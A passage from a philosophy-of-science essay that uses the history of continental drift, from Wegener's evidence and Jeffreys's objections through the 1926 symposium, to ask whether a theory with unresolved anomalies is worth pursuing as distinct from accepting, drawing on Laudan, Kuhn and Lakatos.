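# Whether a research programme with unresolved anomalies is worth pursuing: the case of continental drift

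## Continental drift, its rivals, and the difference between accepting and pursuing a theory

Continental drift is the theory that the Earth's continents move sideways relative to one another over geological time. Alfred Wegener (1880–1930), a German meteorologist, put it forward in 1912. He argued that the present continents are pieces of a single landmass, which he named Pangaea, and have moved apart since it broke up. Most geologists rejected the theory in the 1920s and 1930s, and it stayed out of favour, above all in North America, until new evidence revived it in the 1950s. By the end of the 1960s a much altered version, plate tectonics, had become the common framework of the earth sciences. In plate tectonics the moving pieces are plates, rigid slabs of the Earth's outer shell that carry continents and ocean floor together. The historian Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, puts their average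 speeds at 3 to 10 centimetres a year.

Philosophers of science keep returning to the episode because Wegener's theory had serious unsolved problems when scientists first had to decide how to respond to it, but its central claim was right. People who choose which research to do or fund face the same kind of decision. Funders of speculative work on the safety of advanced AI are a current example.

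### What Wegener claimed, and on what evidence

Wegener was not the first to propose that continents move. Scientific American's *January 6, 1912* lists several forerunners, including Roberto Mantovani, who thought that a slowly expanding Earth had pulled the continents apart, and Frank Taylor, who proposed in 1908 that the Moon's tidal pull had shifted the crust. Wegener's contribution was to collect evidence from many fields and build one argument on it. He first presented it in a lecture to the German Geological Association in Frankfurt on 6 January 1912, published it that year as *The Origin of Continents*, and expanded it in 1915 into a short book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*. Ocean Science History's *The Origin of Oceans* (2016) explains that the title grew to include oceans because a new ocean opens between the pieces when a continent splits, so a theory of where continents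 come from must also explain where oceans come from.

Wegener got the idea from an atlas in 1910, when he noticed how well the east coast of South America matches the west coast of Africa. The underwater edges of the continental shelves match even better than the shorelines. Map-makers had remarked on the resemblance since the sixteenth century, but taken alone it is weak evidence, since two coastlines might look alike by chance. Wegener knew this, and in 1911 he wrote to the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, his future father-in-law, that the coastlines had suggested the idea but the proof had to come from geology.

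Fossils were part of that proof. According to O'Hara's *Continental Drift* (2018), geologists working in Africa and India had concluded as early as the 1870s that those two lands and Australia were once connected, because rocks roughly 300 million years old contain similar plants and reptiles in all three places. Wegener took this material from the existing literature. Many of his opponents agreed that there had once been a connection by land but disagreed with him about what had happened to it.

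The rocks also matched. Belts of folded mountains break off at the Atlantic coast of Europe and seem to resume in North America. This observation, too, was older than the theory of drift, and others had interpreted it differently. The French geologist Marcel Bertrand had traced the same belts across the North Atlantic and supposed that they continued beneath the water.

Supporters of rival theories found the traces of ancient ice harder to explain. Australia, South Africa, India and South America all have beds of glacial debris from about 300 to 250 million years ago, resting on rock scratched by moving ice. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have had to cover most of the southern hemisphere and reach into tropical India, yet geologists had found no certain glacial deposits of that age farther north. A vanished land bridge could explain how reptiles got from Africa to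 India, but not why India was cold enough for glaciers. When Wegener put the southern continents back together, the glaciated areas fitted into a single region around a south pole near the tip of Africa, no larger than the area covered by ice sheets in the last ice age.

In *The Continental Drift Controversy*, a four-volume history of the debate, the philosopher Frankel thinks that Wegener's best argument was the agreement between these separate lines of evidence. Wegener fitted the continents together by their outlines and geology. He and Köppen then used deposits that form only in certain climates to place the reassembled continents in zones of latitude. Matching coastlines did not guarantee that the fossil deserts and glaciers on both sides would fall into sensible climatic belts, but they more or less did.

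### The rival theories and their own anomalies

Émile Argand, a Swiss geologist and an early convert to continental drift, named the two sides. Fixism is the view that continents have kept their relative positions, and mobilism is the view that they have moved sideways. In 1912 the fixists had two main theories, both based on the belief that the Earth had formed hot and had been cooling, and therefore shrinking, ever since.

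The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared the Earth to a drying apple, whose skin wrinkles as the inside shrinks. On his contraction theory, the crust had once been continuous. As the interior shrank, parts of the crust collapsed to form ocean basins, and the parts that stayed up were the continents. Later the continents collapsed in turn, and old sea floor became dry land. The theory explained mountains as wrinkles in the crust, and marine sediments on land as deposits from when that land was sea floor. It also held that Africa, India and South America shared fossils because they were the surviving parts of a larger continent, Gondwanaland, whose other parts had sunk.

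James Dwight Dana, in the United States, also believed in a shrinking Earth, but he held that continents and oceans had formed early and stayed where they were, a view known as the permanence theory. He thought mountains such as the Appalachians run along the edges of continents because pressure from contraction was greatest there. Supporters of permanence could not explain the fossils by saying that whole continents had sunk, so they proposed narrow land bridges and chains of islands that had occasionally risen from the sea floor and sunk again.

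According to Oreskes, three findings undermined contraction theory in the early twentieth century. First, mapping in the Alps and the Appalachians showed that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles. Even if all the shrinkage around one circle of the globe went into a single belt, 300 miles of shortening there would mean that the Earth's radius had decreased by 300 divided by 2π, or nearly 50 miles. Other belts, of other ages, would require further shrinkage. Second, radioactive elements in ordinary rock were found to give off heat, so geologists could no longer take for granted that the Earth was steadily cooling, and without steady cooling there was no reason for it to shrink.

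The third was isostasy, the principle that the crust floats in balance on a denser layer that gives way slowly under load. It goes back to a puzzle in the nineteenth-century survey of India, which Fano and Macchia recount in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*. Surveyors near the Himalayas found that distances worked out from the stars disagreed with distances measured along the ground. The mountains' gravity would distort the astronomical readings, but George Airy and John Pratt each calculated that so much rock should have distorted them more than it did, so something light had to lie underneath. Airy suggested that the crust is thicker under mountains and has deep roots, like an iceberg. Pratt suggested that it reaches the same depth everywhere and is less dense where the surface is high. On either model, a continent rides high because its rock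 is light, so it cannot sink to the level of the deep ocean floor and stay there.

This ruled out Suess's sunken continents, and Wegener made it central to his case. In a letter to Köppen, he argued that the fossils require a former land connection between, say, Africa and South America, so either the connecting land sank or the two continents separated. A continent cannot sink, because "it is lighter than the material on which it rests", so the two must have separated.

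The same principle also made sideways movement easier to imagine. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, which shows that the layer beneath the crust flows when the load on it changes. If continents can move up and down through this layer, perhaps they can also move along it, given enough force and time. This inference is much less secure than the argument against sunken continents, because the weight of the ice explains the vertical movement, while nobody had an equally clear explanation for horizontal movement.

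Both fixist theories also had trouble accounting for water, an objection that the palaeontologist Edgar Dacqué and others pressed between 1915 and 1922, according to Ocean Science History. A land bridge rising from the deep sea would displace enough water that the low-lying parts of every continent ought to have flooded at once, but the rock record contains no matching floods. Contraction had the opposite problem. If great blocks of continent had collapsed into new basins, the water to fill them had to come from somewhere. Wegener could avoid both problems because, on his view, the total areas of land and sea stay about the same and only their arrangement changes.

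Wegener's reasoning by elimination had a gap, because sunken continents and separation are not the only possibilities. In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed that narrow isthmuses like that of Panama had linked the continents at intervals. Fano and Macchia hold that Wegener had already refuted this idea with isostasy, but he died three years before it appeared, and his argument was against bridges made of light continental rock. According to Oreskes, Schuchert and Willis relied on isostasy themselves. In their account, mountain-building forces pushed the isthmuses up and isostasy brought them down again. Oreskes fairly objects that nobody had any evidence for the isthmuses apart from the fossils they were supposed to explain. An isthmus, like any other bridge, also does not explain the ice in India. North American geologists still widely accepted the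 proposal.

### From 1912 to 1968

Wegener lectured in Frankfurt in January 1912 and published his book in 1915, during the First World War. The argument became international only after the third edition of 1922 appeared in English, French, Spanish, Swedish and Russian. In 1924 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys attacked the physics of the theory. In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on it, after which the question looked settled in North America, according to Works in Progress' *on the origin of continents*. Between 1928 and 1931 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents in the hot rock below the crust carry the continents along. Wegener died on the Greenland ice in November 1930. Schuchert and Willis published their isthmus proposal in 1933. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published *Our Wandering Continents*,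 which synthesised the geological evidence for drift but had little effect in North America. The debate then went quiet until the early 1950s, when British groups began to use the magnetism of old rocks to work out where continents had once lain. The idea of sea-floor spreading, in which new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, followed in 1960. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed a magnetic test of it, which succeeded in 1966. In 1967 and 1968 Jason Morgan, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker worked out the geometry of moving plates, and drift became part of plate tectonics.

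### Two kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is a problem that a theory ought to solve but has not. Some anomalies are facts that conflict with the theory. Others are conflicts between the theory and something scientists already accept, such as a law of physics or a successful theory in a neighbouring field. In his analysis of the drift debate, Frankel calls the first kind "anomaly difficulties", using "anomaly" more narrowly than here, and the second kind "theoretical difficulties". He puts missing data in a separate class.

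Contraction had both problems. It could not account for the hundreds of miles of folded rock, and it conflicted with the physics of radioactive heat and isostasy.

Drift's best-known anomaly, the mechanism problem, is of the theoretical kind. No known force could push continents through the ocean floor. Wegener suggested forces that arise from the tides and the Earth's rotation, but Jeffreys calculated that they were far too weak. This objection did not depend on any observation of a continent standing still. Wegener conceded the problem in the last edition of his book, in 1929, writing that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (quoted in NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*). Jeffreys also argued that the rock below the crust was too stiff to let continents through. He based this on measurements of how earthquake waves travel, but applying them to drift required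 the assumption that rock which is rigid under a sudden shock is also rigid under a steady push lasting millions of years.

American geologists also worried that drift conflicted with the work of two colleagues, John Hayford and William Bowie, who had used Pratt's version of isostasy to predict gravity across the United States with great precision. Colliding continents would make the crust thicker in some places than in others, which fits Airy's version of isostasy but not Pratt's. Many Americans kept Pratt's version and gave up drift. Fano and Macchia reply that the success of Pratt's model did not show that Airy's was incompatible with the same measurements, and they seem to be right. Drift conflicted with a favoured interpretation of the data. Still, a geodesist who took up drift would have had to rebuild a tool that worked.

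Plain conflicts with fact were fewer. Geologists of the time took the Squantum Tillite, a rock formation near Boston, for a glacial deposit of the Carboniferous period, but the maps that Köppen and Wegener published in 1924 put Boston close to the equator then. They answered that the deposit was either not glacial or not Carboniferous, which must have sounded like special pleading. Geologists much later moved it to a far older period. Wegener also thought that Greenland had parted from Europe so recently that the two should still be separating at about two metres a year. That rate was too high by a factor of a hundred or so, but the mistake lay in his dating and did not undermine the claim that continents move. An international longitude campaign between 1925 and 1933 found no significant movement, but its instruments could not have detected a slow drift over so few years, so its result belongs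 with Frankel's missing data.

The most serious objections to drift came from physics and from neighbouring theories, while much of the geological evidence favoured it. A conflict with well-tested physics can be a stronger reason to doubt a theory than a geological observation it struggles to explain. Wegener himself had rejected the hypothesis of sunken continents because of such a conflict, so he had little ground for objecting when others used the same kind of argument against drift.

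### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Historians usually say that geologists "rejected" drift, a word that covers both not adopting the theory and not working on it. Frankel writes that for some forty years few scientists adopted the theory or used it as a basis for research or teaching. Declining to adopt a theory is a judgement about its truth or merits, while declining to do research on it is a choice about how to spend one's time, so a person might reasonably decline to do one and still do the other.

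Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting and pursuing a theory in 1977, and Fischer (2026) traces the present debate back to this distinction in *Scientific Promise*. For Laudan, accepting a theory means choosing it from a group of competitors and treating it "as if it were true". Pursuing a theory means developing it, testing it, or using it to make progress elsewhere. Scientists often pursue theories that Laudan calls "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". They can even alternate between working in two traditions that contradict each other, although it would be odd to alternate between contradictory beliefs.

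The early history of drift has good examples of how people can support work on a theory without accepting it. When Wegener was expanding his argument at Marburg during the First World War, he asked Hans Cloos, a young geologist there, to supply him with geological facts. Cloos helped despite being sceptical, and he later became one of the leading fixists in Europe. In 1923 du Toit travelled to South America to check whether its rocks matched those of South Africa as closely as Wegener claimed. The Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for the trip after the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly lobbied it on du Toit's behalf. To fund the trip, the Institution only had to think the comparison worth making, even if it did not believe in drift.

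A theory can also be acceptable yet offer little to pursue. Ernan McMullin pointed out in 1976 that some of the best-established theories leave very little research to do, whereas a theory full of untested suggestions may offer plenty because so much of it is unsettled. Fischer gives a medical example of the second kind. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren first proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most research at the time favoured excess acid as the cause, so their theory was not yet acceptable, but it gave researchers a great deal to investigate.

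Laudan needed the distinction to deal with what philosophers call the problem of innovation. Suppose scientists should accept only theories that have passed demanding tests, and should work only with theories they accept. A new theory has passed few tests, so nobody would accept it or do the work of developing and testing it, and it could never gain support. Paul Feyerabend made the same complaint when he wrote that demanding a guarantee of performance before research begins is "putting the cart before the horse".

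Hans Reichenbach and other logical positivists had earlier avoided this problem by holding that how scientists arrive at theories is a matter for psychologists and historians, and that reasons matter only when a finished theory is tested against the evidence. Fischer answers that scientists do give reasons for pursuing one line of work over another, and that these reasons can be good or bad. His example is Copernicus, who had no finished system to rival Ptolemy's but judged that further repairs to the old astronomy were unlikely to make it both simpler and more accurate, and that a fresh start might do better.

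Laudan drops the second rule and lets scientists work on theories they do not accept. This removes the paradox, but by itself it gives very little guidance, because nearly every bad theory is also one that scientists do not accept. Mantovani's expanding Earth theory drew on some of the same evidence as Wegener's drift but proved fruitless. If the only rule were that pursuit requires less evidence than acceptance, both theories would qualify for pursuit. As Fischer says, pursuit needs its own standards, on which a poorly supported theory can sometimes score higher than a well-supported one. Philosophers call the quality that such standards would measure pursuitworthiness, and they ask whether single theories, experiments, and whole research programmes have it. A research programme is a series of theories that share central claims and a method for developing them.

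Whether drift was worth pursuing has to be judged from what geologists knew at the time, not from our knowledge of how the debate ended. The judgement also depends on who is choosing. One can think it valuable for the profession that somebody studies drift without concluding that a given palaeontologist in Kansas ought to drop her own work to do it. Dunja Šešelja and her colleagues mark this difference by separating evaluative stances from research directives. A theory may also be worth some effort but less worthwhile than other work that the same people could do with the same money.

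Continental drift had several kinds of unsolved problems, and a geologist in 1930 could see most of them. How much should such problems count against working on a theory, as distinct from believing it?

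## The case that drift's unsolved problems were reason enough to leave it alone

One view is that drift's problems were bad enough for a sensible geologist to work on something else. Drift's critics were largely right about the physics. Neither of the forces Wegener proposed could move a continent, and continents do not plough through the ocean floor as he supposed.

### Wegener's forces and Jeffreys's figures

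Wegener called one of his forces *Polflucht*, or flight from the poles. Because the Earth bulges slightly at the equator, the direction of "down" changes a little with height. A floating continent's centre of gravity is above that of the denser rock it displaces, so its weight and buoyancy do not quite line up, and the small leftover force pushes it towards the equator. His other force came from the tides. The pull of the Moon and Sun slows the Earth's rotation, and Wegener thought it might slow the crust more than the interior, so that continents slipped westwards. A westward slip would fit his account of the Americas moving away from Europe and Africa.

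Wegener did not claim much for these forces. In the 1915 edition of his book, quoted in Krause (2006), he called flight from the poles unproven for the time being.

According to the Linda Hall Library, Harold Jeffreys, who taught at Cambridge, gave drift a single paragraph in an appendix to his 1924 book and called it "impossible", because a small force cannot push a whole continent across a sea floor. In *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, Holmes reported how small Jeffreys had found Wegener's forces to be. Holmes believed in drift but wanted to replace those forces with his own currents.

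Jeffreys put the force of flight from the poles at no more than about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre (500 pascals), roughly the pressure under five centimetres of water. The tidal force falls even further short of what drift requires. It would have to be ten billion times as strong to produce the effects that drift's supporters wanted, and at that strength it would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. Supporters could not reply that physicists had underestimated the tidal force, because it also lengthens the day, and a force anywhere near the required size would have stopped the Earth's rotation long ago.

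Whether a tiny force could move a continent over hundreds of millions of years depends on the mantle, the thick layer of rock between the crust and the core. If mantle rock has strength, in the physicist's sense, it does not flow until the force on it passes some threshold, and a force below the threshold has no effect however long it lasts. If the rock has viscosity but no strength, it yields to any force, at a speed equal to the force per unit area times the thickness of the yielding layer, divided by the viscosity. Geophysicists today often put the mantle's viscosity at around 10²¹ pascal-seconds. By a rough calculation, with a yielding layer 100 kilometres thick, 500 pascals would then move a continent less than two metres in a million years, whereas the South Atlantic has opened by tens of kilometres in each million years. Jeffreys used his own values and, as Holmes reported it, also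 concluded that flight from the poles could not move the crust over the interior in any reasonable time.

Holmes also argued that, because the young Earth's interior was much more fluid, flight from the poles should have spread the continents symmetrically about the equator early on. They are not spread that way today, so if continents move, something stronger has pushed them the other way. In 1926 William Bowie, the American geodesist whose work on isostasy appeared in the last section, raised the same difficulty, asking why so many of Wegener's floating continents had gathered in the northern hemisphere and why some had evidently moved away from the equator.

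Jeffreys's more ambitious argument was that the mantle is too stiff to let a continent through, whatever force one proposes. His evidence was that earthquake waves that shake rock from side to side, which can travel only through rigid material, pass through the mantle. Holmes accepted that the waves show the layer is highly rigid but denied that they show it is crystalline. A glassy layer would carry the same waves and might still have no strength against a push that lasted millions of years. Neither man could settle this in 1930, because nobody could test mantle rock over such long periods.

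Geologists had a version of the stiffness problem that did not rely on earthquake waves. Wegener explained the mountains along the Pacific side of the Americas as the front of a continent, crumpled by pushing against the ocean floor. The floor had to resist for the continent to crumple, but it also had to give way for the continent to advance, and a continent weak enough to crumple against it hardly seems strong enough to cut through it. Chester Longwell of Yale objected that to treat the ocean floor as having no strength against slow forces "takes no account of mountain structure". Bowie asked why, if the rock there had no strength, violent earthquakes occurred in it and the sea floor kept its steep relief. Wegener had no good answer, and later geologists avoided the problem only by giving up the idea that continents plough through the ocean floor.

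Wegener also thought that Greenland had broken away from Europe only 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, which would have required it to move between 11 and 36 metres a year, depending on the date and where the gap is measured. The North Atlantic widens by only about two centimetres a year. The force needed to move a continent through a viscous layer rises in proportion to its speed, so moving it about a thousand times too fast would take about a thousand times too much force. But even if all of Wegener's exaggeration lay behind Jeffreys's tidal figure, correcting it would only reduce the shortfall in force from a factor of about ten billion to about ten million.

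Wegener counted Greenland as an advantage for his theory. In his contribution to the American symposium of 1926, he argued that drift, unlike every other geological theory, could be verified by astronomical observation, and that exact measurements were under way. But these measurements test a particular rate of drift. In eight years Greenland would move about 160 metres at twenty metres a year, which is within Wegener's range, but only about sixteen centimetres at the true rate. A null result could therefore refute his dating without ruling out slow drift.

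Rachel Laudan gives the physical objection in its strongest form. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a survey of the philosophical literature, reports her view that any conceivable mechanism for drift, and not just the known ones, would have conflicted with the accepted view that the Earth's interior is solid. This was a more serious problem than lacking a mechanism, since scientists can reasonably hope to fill a gap, but they must give something up to remove a contradiction. Laudan also points out that isostasy conflicted with a solid interior, and that geologists accepted it anyway because the evidence for it was overwhelming. They had therefore shown that they would set aside this piece of physics if the observations were good enough. The symposium was mainly about whether Wegener's were.

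### The symposium of 1926

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists held its symposium in New York and published the papers in 1928. Krill's *Not Getting the Drift* (2009) reprints the abstracts and long extracts. Krill is a geologist with an open grievance against Wegener's opponents, so his comments need some care, but readers can check many of them against the extracts. The Dutch oil geologist W. A. J. M. van Waterschoot van der Gracht edited the 1928 volume and wanted his colleagues to use drift as a working hypothesis.

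Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago listed eighteen numbered objections in five pages, mostly without supporting evidence. He wrote that the Americas fit very badly against the Old World, except where the corner of Brazil meets the Gulf of Guinea, and not especially well even there. If Wegener were right, the rocks on the two sides of the Atlantic should match province by province, but H. S. Washington had found that they did not. Chamberlin held that the framework of the present continents dated from the Precambrian, the earliest and longest stretch of the Earth's history, and that nothing in the rocks showed a great landmass splitting apart in comparatively recent times.

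Other objections concerned Wegener's way of arguing. Chamberlin found much of it "very superficial" and called the hypothesis "foot-loose", meaning that it took liberties with the globe and ignored awkward facts. He also repeated a remark from a 1922 geological meeting that anyone who believed Wegener would have to forget seventy years of learning and start again. Historians often quote the remark as Chamberlin's own.

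Rollin Chamberlin also had a rival theory, the planetesimal hypothesis, which was largely the work of his father, Thomas Chamberlin, and held that the Earth had grown from small solid bodies. He thought that it explained the shortening of the crust and was part of a comprehensive account of the planet, whereas Wegener had described only one break-up of one landmass. David White made a similar objection at the symposium, asking why continents that could drift apart so late in the Earth's history had not broken up in earlier and greater upheavals. Van der Gracht offered an answer in the same volume, suggesting that an older Atlantic had existed and closed, raising the mountain belts now found on both sides of the present ocean. Krill notes that geologists today accept such an ocean and call it Iapetus.

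Charles Schuchert, the Yale palaeontologist, tested Wegener's reconstruction on a globe. When he closed the Atlantic, a gap of 1,200 miles opened between Central and South America, and one of 600 miles between Alaska and Siberia. The second gap was a problem because it put deep ocean where animals had migrated between Asia and North America. He also argued that if Africa and South America had been joined, between 50 and 75 per cent of their marine species should be identical, but he found about 5 per cent. He described an ancient trough of sediments in eastern Brazil that appeared to have no continuation in Africa, and called this "a crushing blow" to Wegener.

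Some of these anomalies shrank when re-examined. Philip Lake, a British critic, had calculated that on Wegener's reconstruction the mountains of Argentina missed their supposed continuation in South Africa by 1,200 miles. Schuchert repeated the figure, although according to Krill his own globe gave no more than 350, and Edward Bullard's 1965 reconstruction left no mismatch. Geologists later traced Schuchert's Brazilian trough into Africa. The critics could not have known these later results in 1926, but they did know that large parts of both continents were poorly mapped, so they had reason to be careful about arguing from what nobody had found.

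Longwell tested the coastline argument by sliding Australia into the Arabian Sea, between Africa and India. It could be made to fit there tolerably well, although it had never been there. Krill calls this a forced fit and a waste of three pages, but it is a reasonable warning against trusting outlines. However, Longwell admitted that he had no evidence besides the outline for putting Australia there. His example therefore differs from Africa and South America, which also share rock sequences, fossils and traces of ice.

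Bailey Willis of Stanford argued that the good fit was evidence against drift. If South America had pushed westwards hard enough to fold the Andes, its trailing edge should have been under tension, and large pieces of it should have broken off and sunk along faults, spoiling the matching outline. Since the outline matched so well, Willis concluded that the continents had not moved apart. Krill concedes that Willis was right about what Wegener's mechanism implied. The objection does not apply, however, if a continent can move without ploughing through anything.

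The contributors were less hostile to the general idea than these objections suggest. Van der Gracht observed that most critics of Wegener's theory said they were not fundamentally opposed to continental movement, even on a considerable scale. John Joly, a physicist and geologist from Dublin, thought such movement not improbable. Joseph Singewald of Johns Hopkins did not find Wegener's reasoning wholly convincing but gave the theory "a great degree of probability". Even Schuchert ended by conceding that continents seemed to have moved horizontally, and left the distance and directions to future work.

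Historians commonly treat the symposium as the event that turned American geologists against drift, and many think its papers gave good grounds for rejecting mobilism altogether. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes both claims and points out that Americans had discussed the theory at length before 1926. The volume's concessions support it on the second claim. Several contributors declined to reject all continental movement, which makes the papers hard to read as a refutation of it.

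### Oreskes on why Americans rejected drift

Although the objections to drift were mixed, Americans rejected the theory firmly. Oreskes attributes this to three commitments that American geologists had made before they heard of drift. She says the usual explanation, that Wegener had no mechanism, is false.

American geologists valued the method of multiple working hypotheses, which Thomas Chamberlin had set out in a famous paper of 1889. Chamberlin worried that a scientist with a single explanation grows fond of it and begins to notice only the facts that suit it. To prevent this, he wanted investigators to draw up several explanations at the outset and develop and test them side by side. Oreskes argues that Americans also associated the method with democracy, because it was pluralistic and resisted authority. Wegener seemed to them to have started with a theory and then looked for support.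 Lake had complained in a 1922 review that Wegener was "not seeking truth; he is advocating a cause", and Schuchert quoted the remark at the symposium.

Rollin Chamberlin is an obvious problem for this explanation, because he did not follow his own father's method. He compared drift with his father's theory of the Earth's origin and dismissed it in five pages, and Krill says that he refused to use a perfectly serviceable hypothesis. This does not refute Oreskes, because people often hold others to standards that they neglect themselves. But it does suggest that in some cases the talk of method made a dislike that had other causes look respectable.

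A second difficulty matters more for the question of pursuit. Chamberlin's method is a rule about what to work on, and an investigator who follows it keeps developing explanations that she thinks less likely than others. Rachel Laudan's example is the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson, who around 1960 was working on contraction, expansion and convection currents at the same time. On this reading, an American who accepted the method had good reason to object to the tone of Wegener's book but no reason to drop his hypothesis, since someone else could compare it fairly with the alternatives if Wegener would not.

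The other two commitments were to Pratt's version of isostasy, which colliding continents would have contradicted, and to uniformitarianism, the principle that geologists should interpret the past by what they observe in the present. Palaeontologists relied on uniformitarianism when they inferred ancient climate zones from fossil animals. But on Wegener's theory, land and sea had once been arranged quite differently, which would have changed ocean currents and climates, so a continent in the tropics might not have had tropical animals. Oreskes thinks American geologists feared losing the principle that made their subject a science.

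She supports her case against the mechanism explanation partly with the mechanisms that people did propose. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that sediment building up at a continent's edges unbalances it until it breaks and slides downhill over a glassy layer. Joly thought radioactive heat periodically melts the rock underneath, allowing even weak forces to move the continents. Geologists read Holmes's papers widely, and many thought he had found the cause, but American opposition did not soften. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, adds that the profession badly needed a new theory. Daly complained in 1921 of its "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". When geologists accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s, they still had not agreed on what drives the plates.

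This is strong evidence that the missing mechanism does not explain why Americans were so much more hostile to drift than Europeans, since Jeffreys's figures were the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Differences in local experience may explain part of the gap. Van der Gracht thought Europeans were readier to accept large horizontal movements because they could study the Alps, and Works in Progress reports that Frankel also traces the split to local geology. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* summarises figures from the sociologist John Stewart, who found that scientists familiar with southern-hemisphere material tended to favour drift, and that the more a scientist had published before taking a position, the more negative that position was likely to be.

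Yet most European geologists did not adopt drift either, so differences between American and European geologists cannot explain why it failed to persuade most of both groups. The mechanisms people proposed did not necessarily work, either. Jeffreys argued against Joly's that rock hot enough to melt under those conditions would stay molten, and that tides still could not move the crust at the required rate. At the symposium, Longwell, Bowie, Berry and Chamberlin all appealed to geophysics. Most likely, the mechanism problem kept many geologists everywhere from accepting drift, and the commitments Oreskes describes made Americans treat a doubtful theory as a disreputable one. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), she records that they even called it "unscientific".

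Knowing why geologists rejected drift is not enough to judge whether the rejection was justified. A geologist may dislike a theory for poor reasons even when there are good ones.

### Belief, Wegener's version, and further work

There were good reasons not to believe in drift in 1930. Physicists whom geologists had reason to trust said the mantle was too stiff to allow it, and much of the evidence for drift consisted of resemblances. Oreskes herself argued in a 1988 article that judgements of similarity between rocks and fossils depended heavily on the observer, whereas geophysicists in the 1960s had measurements. Fano and Macchia reply that the evidence available in the 1930s would have allowed a rational scientist to accept drift. They may be right, but that would not show that doubt was unreasonable.

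Many of the objections, though, counted only against Wegener's own version of the theory. If flight from the poles and the tides are too weak to move continents, some other force might still move them. The objections about Greenland's speed, the crumpling ocean floor, Willis's missing faults and the single late break-up also applied only to his version. A reader in 1928 could already see that someone might reject Wegener's account of the movement and still accept that continents moved, because the symposium volume contained other versions of drift. G. A. F. Molengraaff, a Dutch geologist, rejected Wegener's mainly westward drift and proposed that the Mid-Atlantic Ridge was the scar of the original split, with America moving west from it and Africa east. He cited new gravity measurements taken from a submarine, which fitted his suggestion that the ridge consists of dense volcanic rock.

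The argument from stiffness was different because it threatened every version of drift in which continents move through or over the mantle. If it had been secure, it would have been an excellent reason not to work on drift. But it depended on the inference from earthquake waves that Holmes disputed, and the slow rise of Scandinavia was evidence against it. Geologists also had a recent reason to be wary when physicists called something impossible. Lord Kelvin had calculated from the Earth's cooling that it was between 20 and 400 million years old. By 1915 Holmes treated 1,600 million years as the known age, based on other evidence.

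The critics seldom discussed whether anyone should work on drift. When Daly wrote that geologists were "going slow" in placing moving continents among the accepted principles of science, he was discussing acceptance, and he was meanwhile working on a mechanism of his own. Longwell came closer to the question when he said that if Wegener or anyone else could throw light on the origin of mountains he was "entitled to a hearing". But he wanted to test the theory with exceptional severity because accepting it would mean discarding so much else. That is a sensible reason to demand more evidence before believing the theory, but not a reason to decline to collect it, since someone has to carry out the severe tests.

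Two contributors did address whether drift was worth pursuing. Chamberlin wrote that geologists must either change most of the rules of their game or "pass the hypothesis by". His only argument for passing it by was how much they would otherwise have to change, but they would have to change the rules only if the hypothesis succeeded. Edward Berry, a palaeontologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it "futile to discuss the interior of the earth until we have more facts". The historian Robert Muir Wood later made a related complaint, that drift offered nothing to measure and was kept going only by discussion.

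Berry's remark could have become a serious argument. Drift's worst problem lay in the physics of the mantle, and a palaeontologist could not solve it by finding more fossils. More species common to Brazil and Africa would not have helped explain what force could move the continents. Geodesists were already making the only direct test anyone had proposed. An American stratigrapher with useful work to do at home might well have concluded that it was sensible to wait for better physics.

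That argument is sound for her, but it applies to fewer people than Berry's "we" suggests. A geologist in South Africa could compare local strata with those of Argentina, at modest cost, and learn something about both places even if the continents had never moved. A geophysicist could study how rock behaves under small forces over long periods, which had to be understood before anyone could say whether Jeffreys was right. The stiffness problem gave geophysicists something to work on, and Berry's call for more facts was, if anything, a reason for them to do that work.

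## The case for judging a programme by its growth: Lakatos and Laudan

Drift's critics drew up long lists of things that Wegener could not explain. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, would have given little weight to the length of such a list, because he thought one could be drawn up for any theory. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught in London, agreed, and wrote in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978) that theories are "born refuted". If they are right, a geologist in 1930 could not decide whether to work on drift by asking whether it had anomalies, since the rival theories of permanence and contraction had them too. Lakatos and Larry Laudan proposed that she look instead at how a programme has been growing.

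### Why the presence of anomalies settles so little

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a framework of theory, methods and model solutions. They treat most unexplained results as puzzles they will eventually solve within the paradigm, and they set aside the ones they can't solve. They lose confidence in the paradigm only when important anomalies remain unsolved for a long time, and even then they keep it until they have another to replace it.

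According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, Kuhn also shifted philosophers from evaluating single theories to evaluating paradigms, which persist through small changes of theory. Philosophers could now distinguish revising a framework from abandoning it. This distinction is useful for continental drift because many objections of the 1920s applied only to Wegener's own version of the theory.

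Lakatos supports the point about anomalies with famous cases. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that the theory could not properly explain the Moon's motion. Einstein published his theory of relativity in 1905, and that same year the physicist Walter Kaufmann announced measurements that conflicted with it. Anyone who dropped theories on meeting a contrary result would have dropped both. Lakatos was arguing against a simple version of Karl Popper's philosophy, in which honest scientists say in advance what result would make them give up a theory, and give it up if they get that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos thought history counted against this rule, because too many scientists had behaved irrationally by its standard.

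Lakatos's examples, however, are theories that later succeeded. They show that a contrary result can be a poor reason to stop work, but not how often it is a good one. He needed another test to tell the two kinds of case apart.

### The hard core, the protective belt and the test of progress

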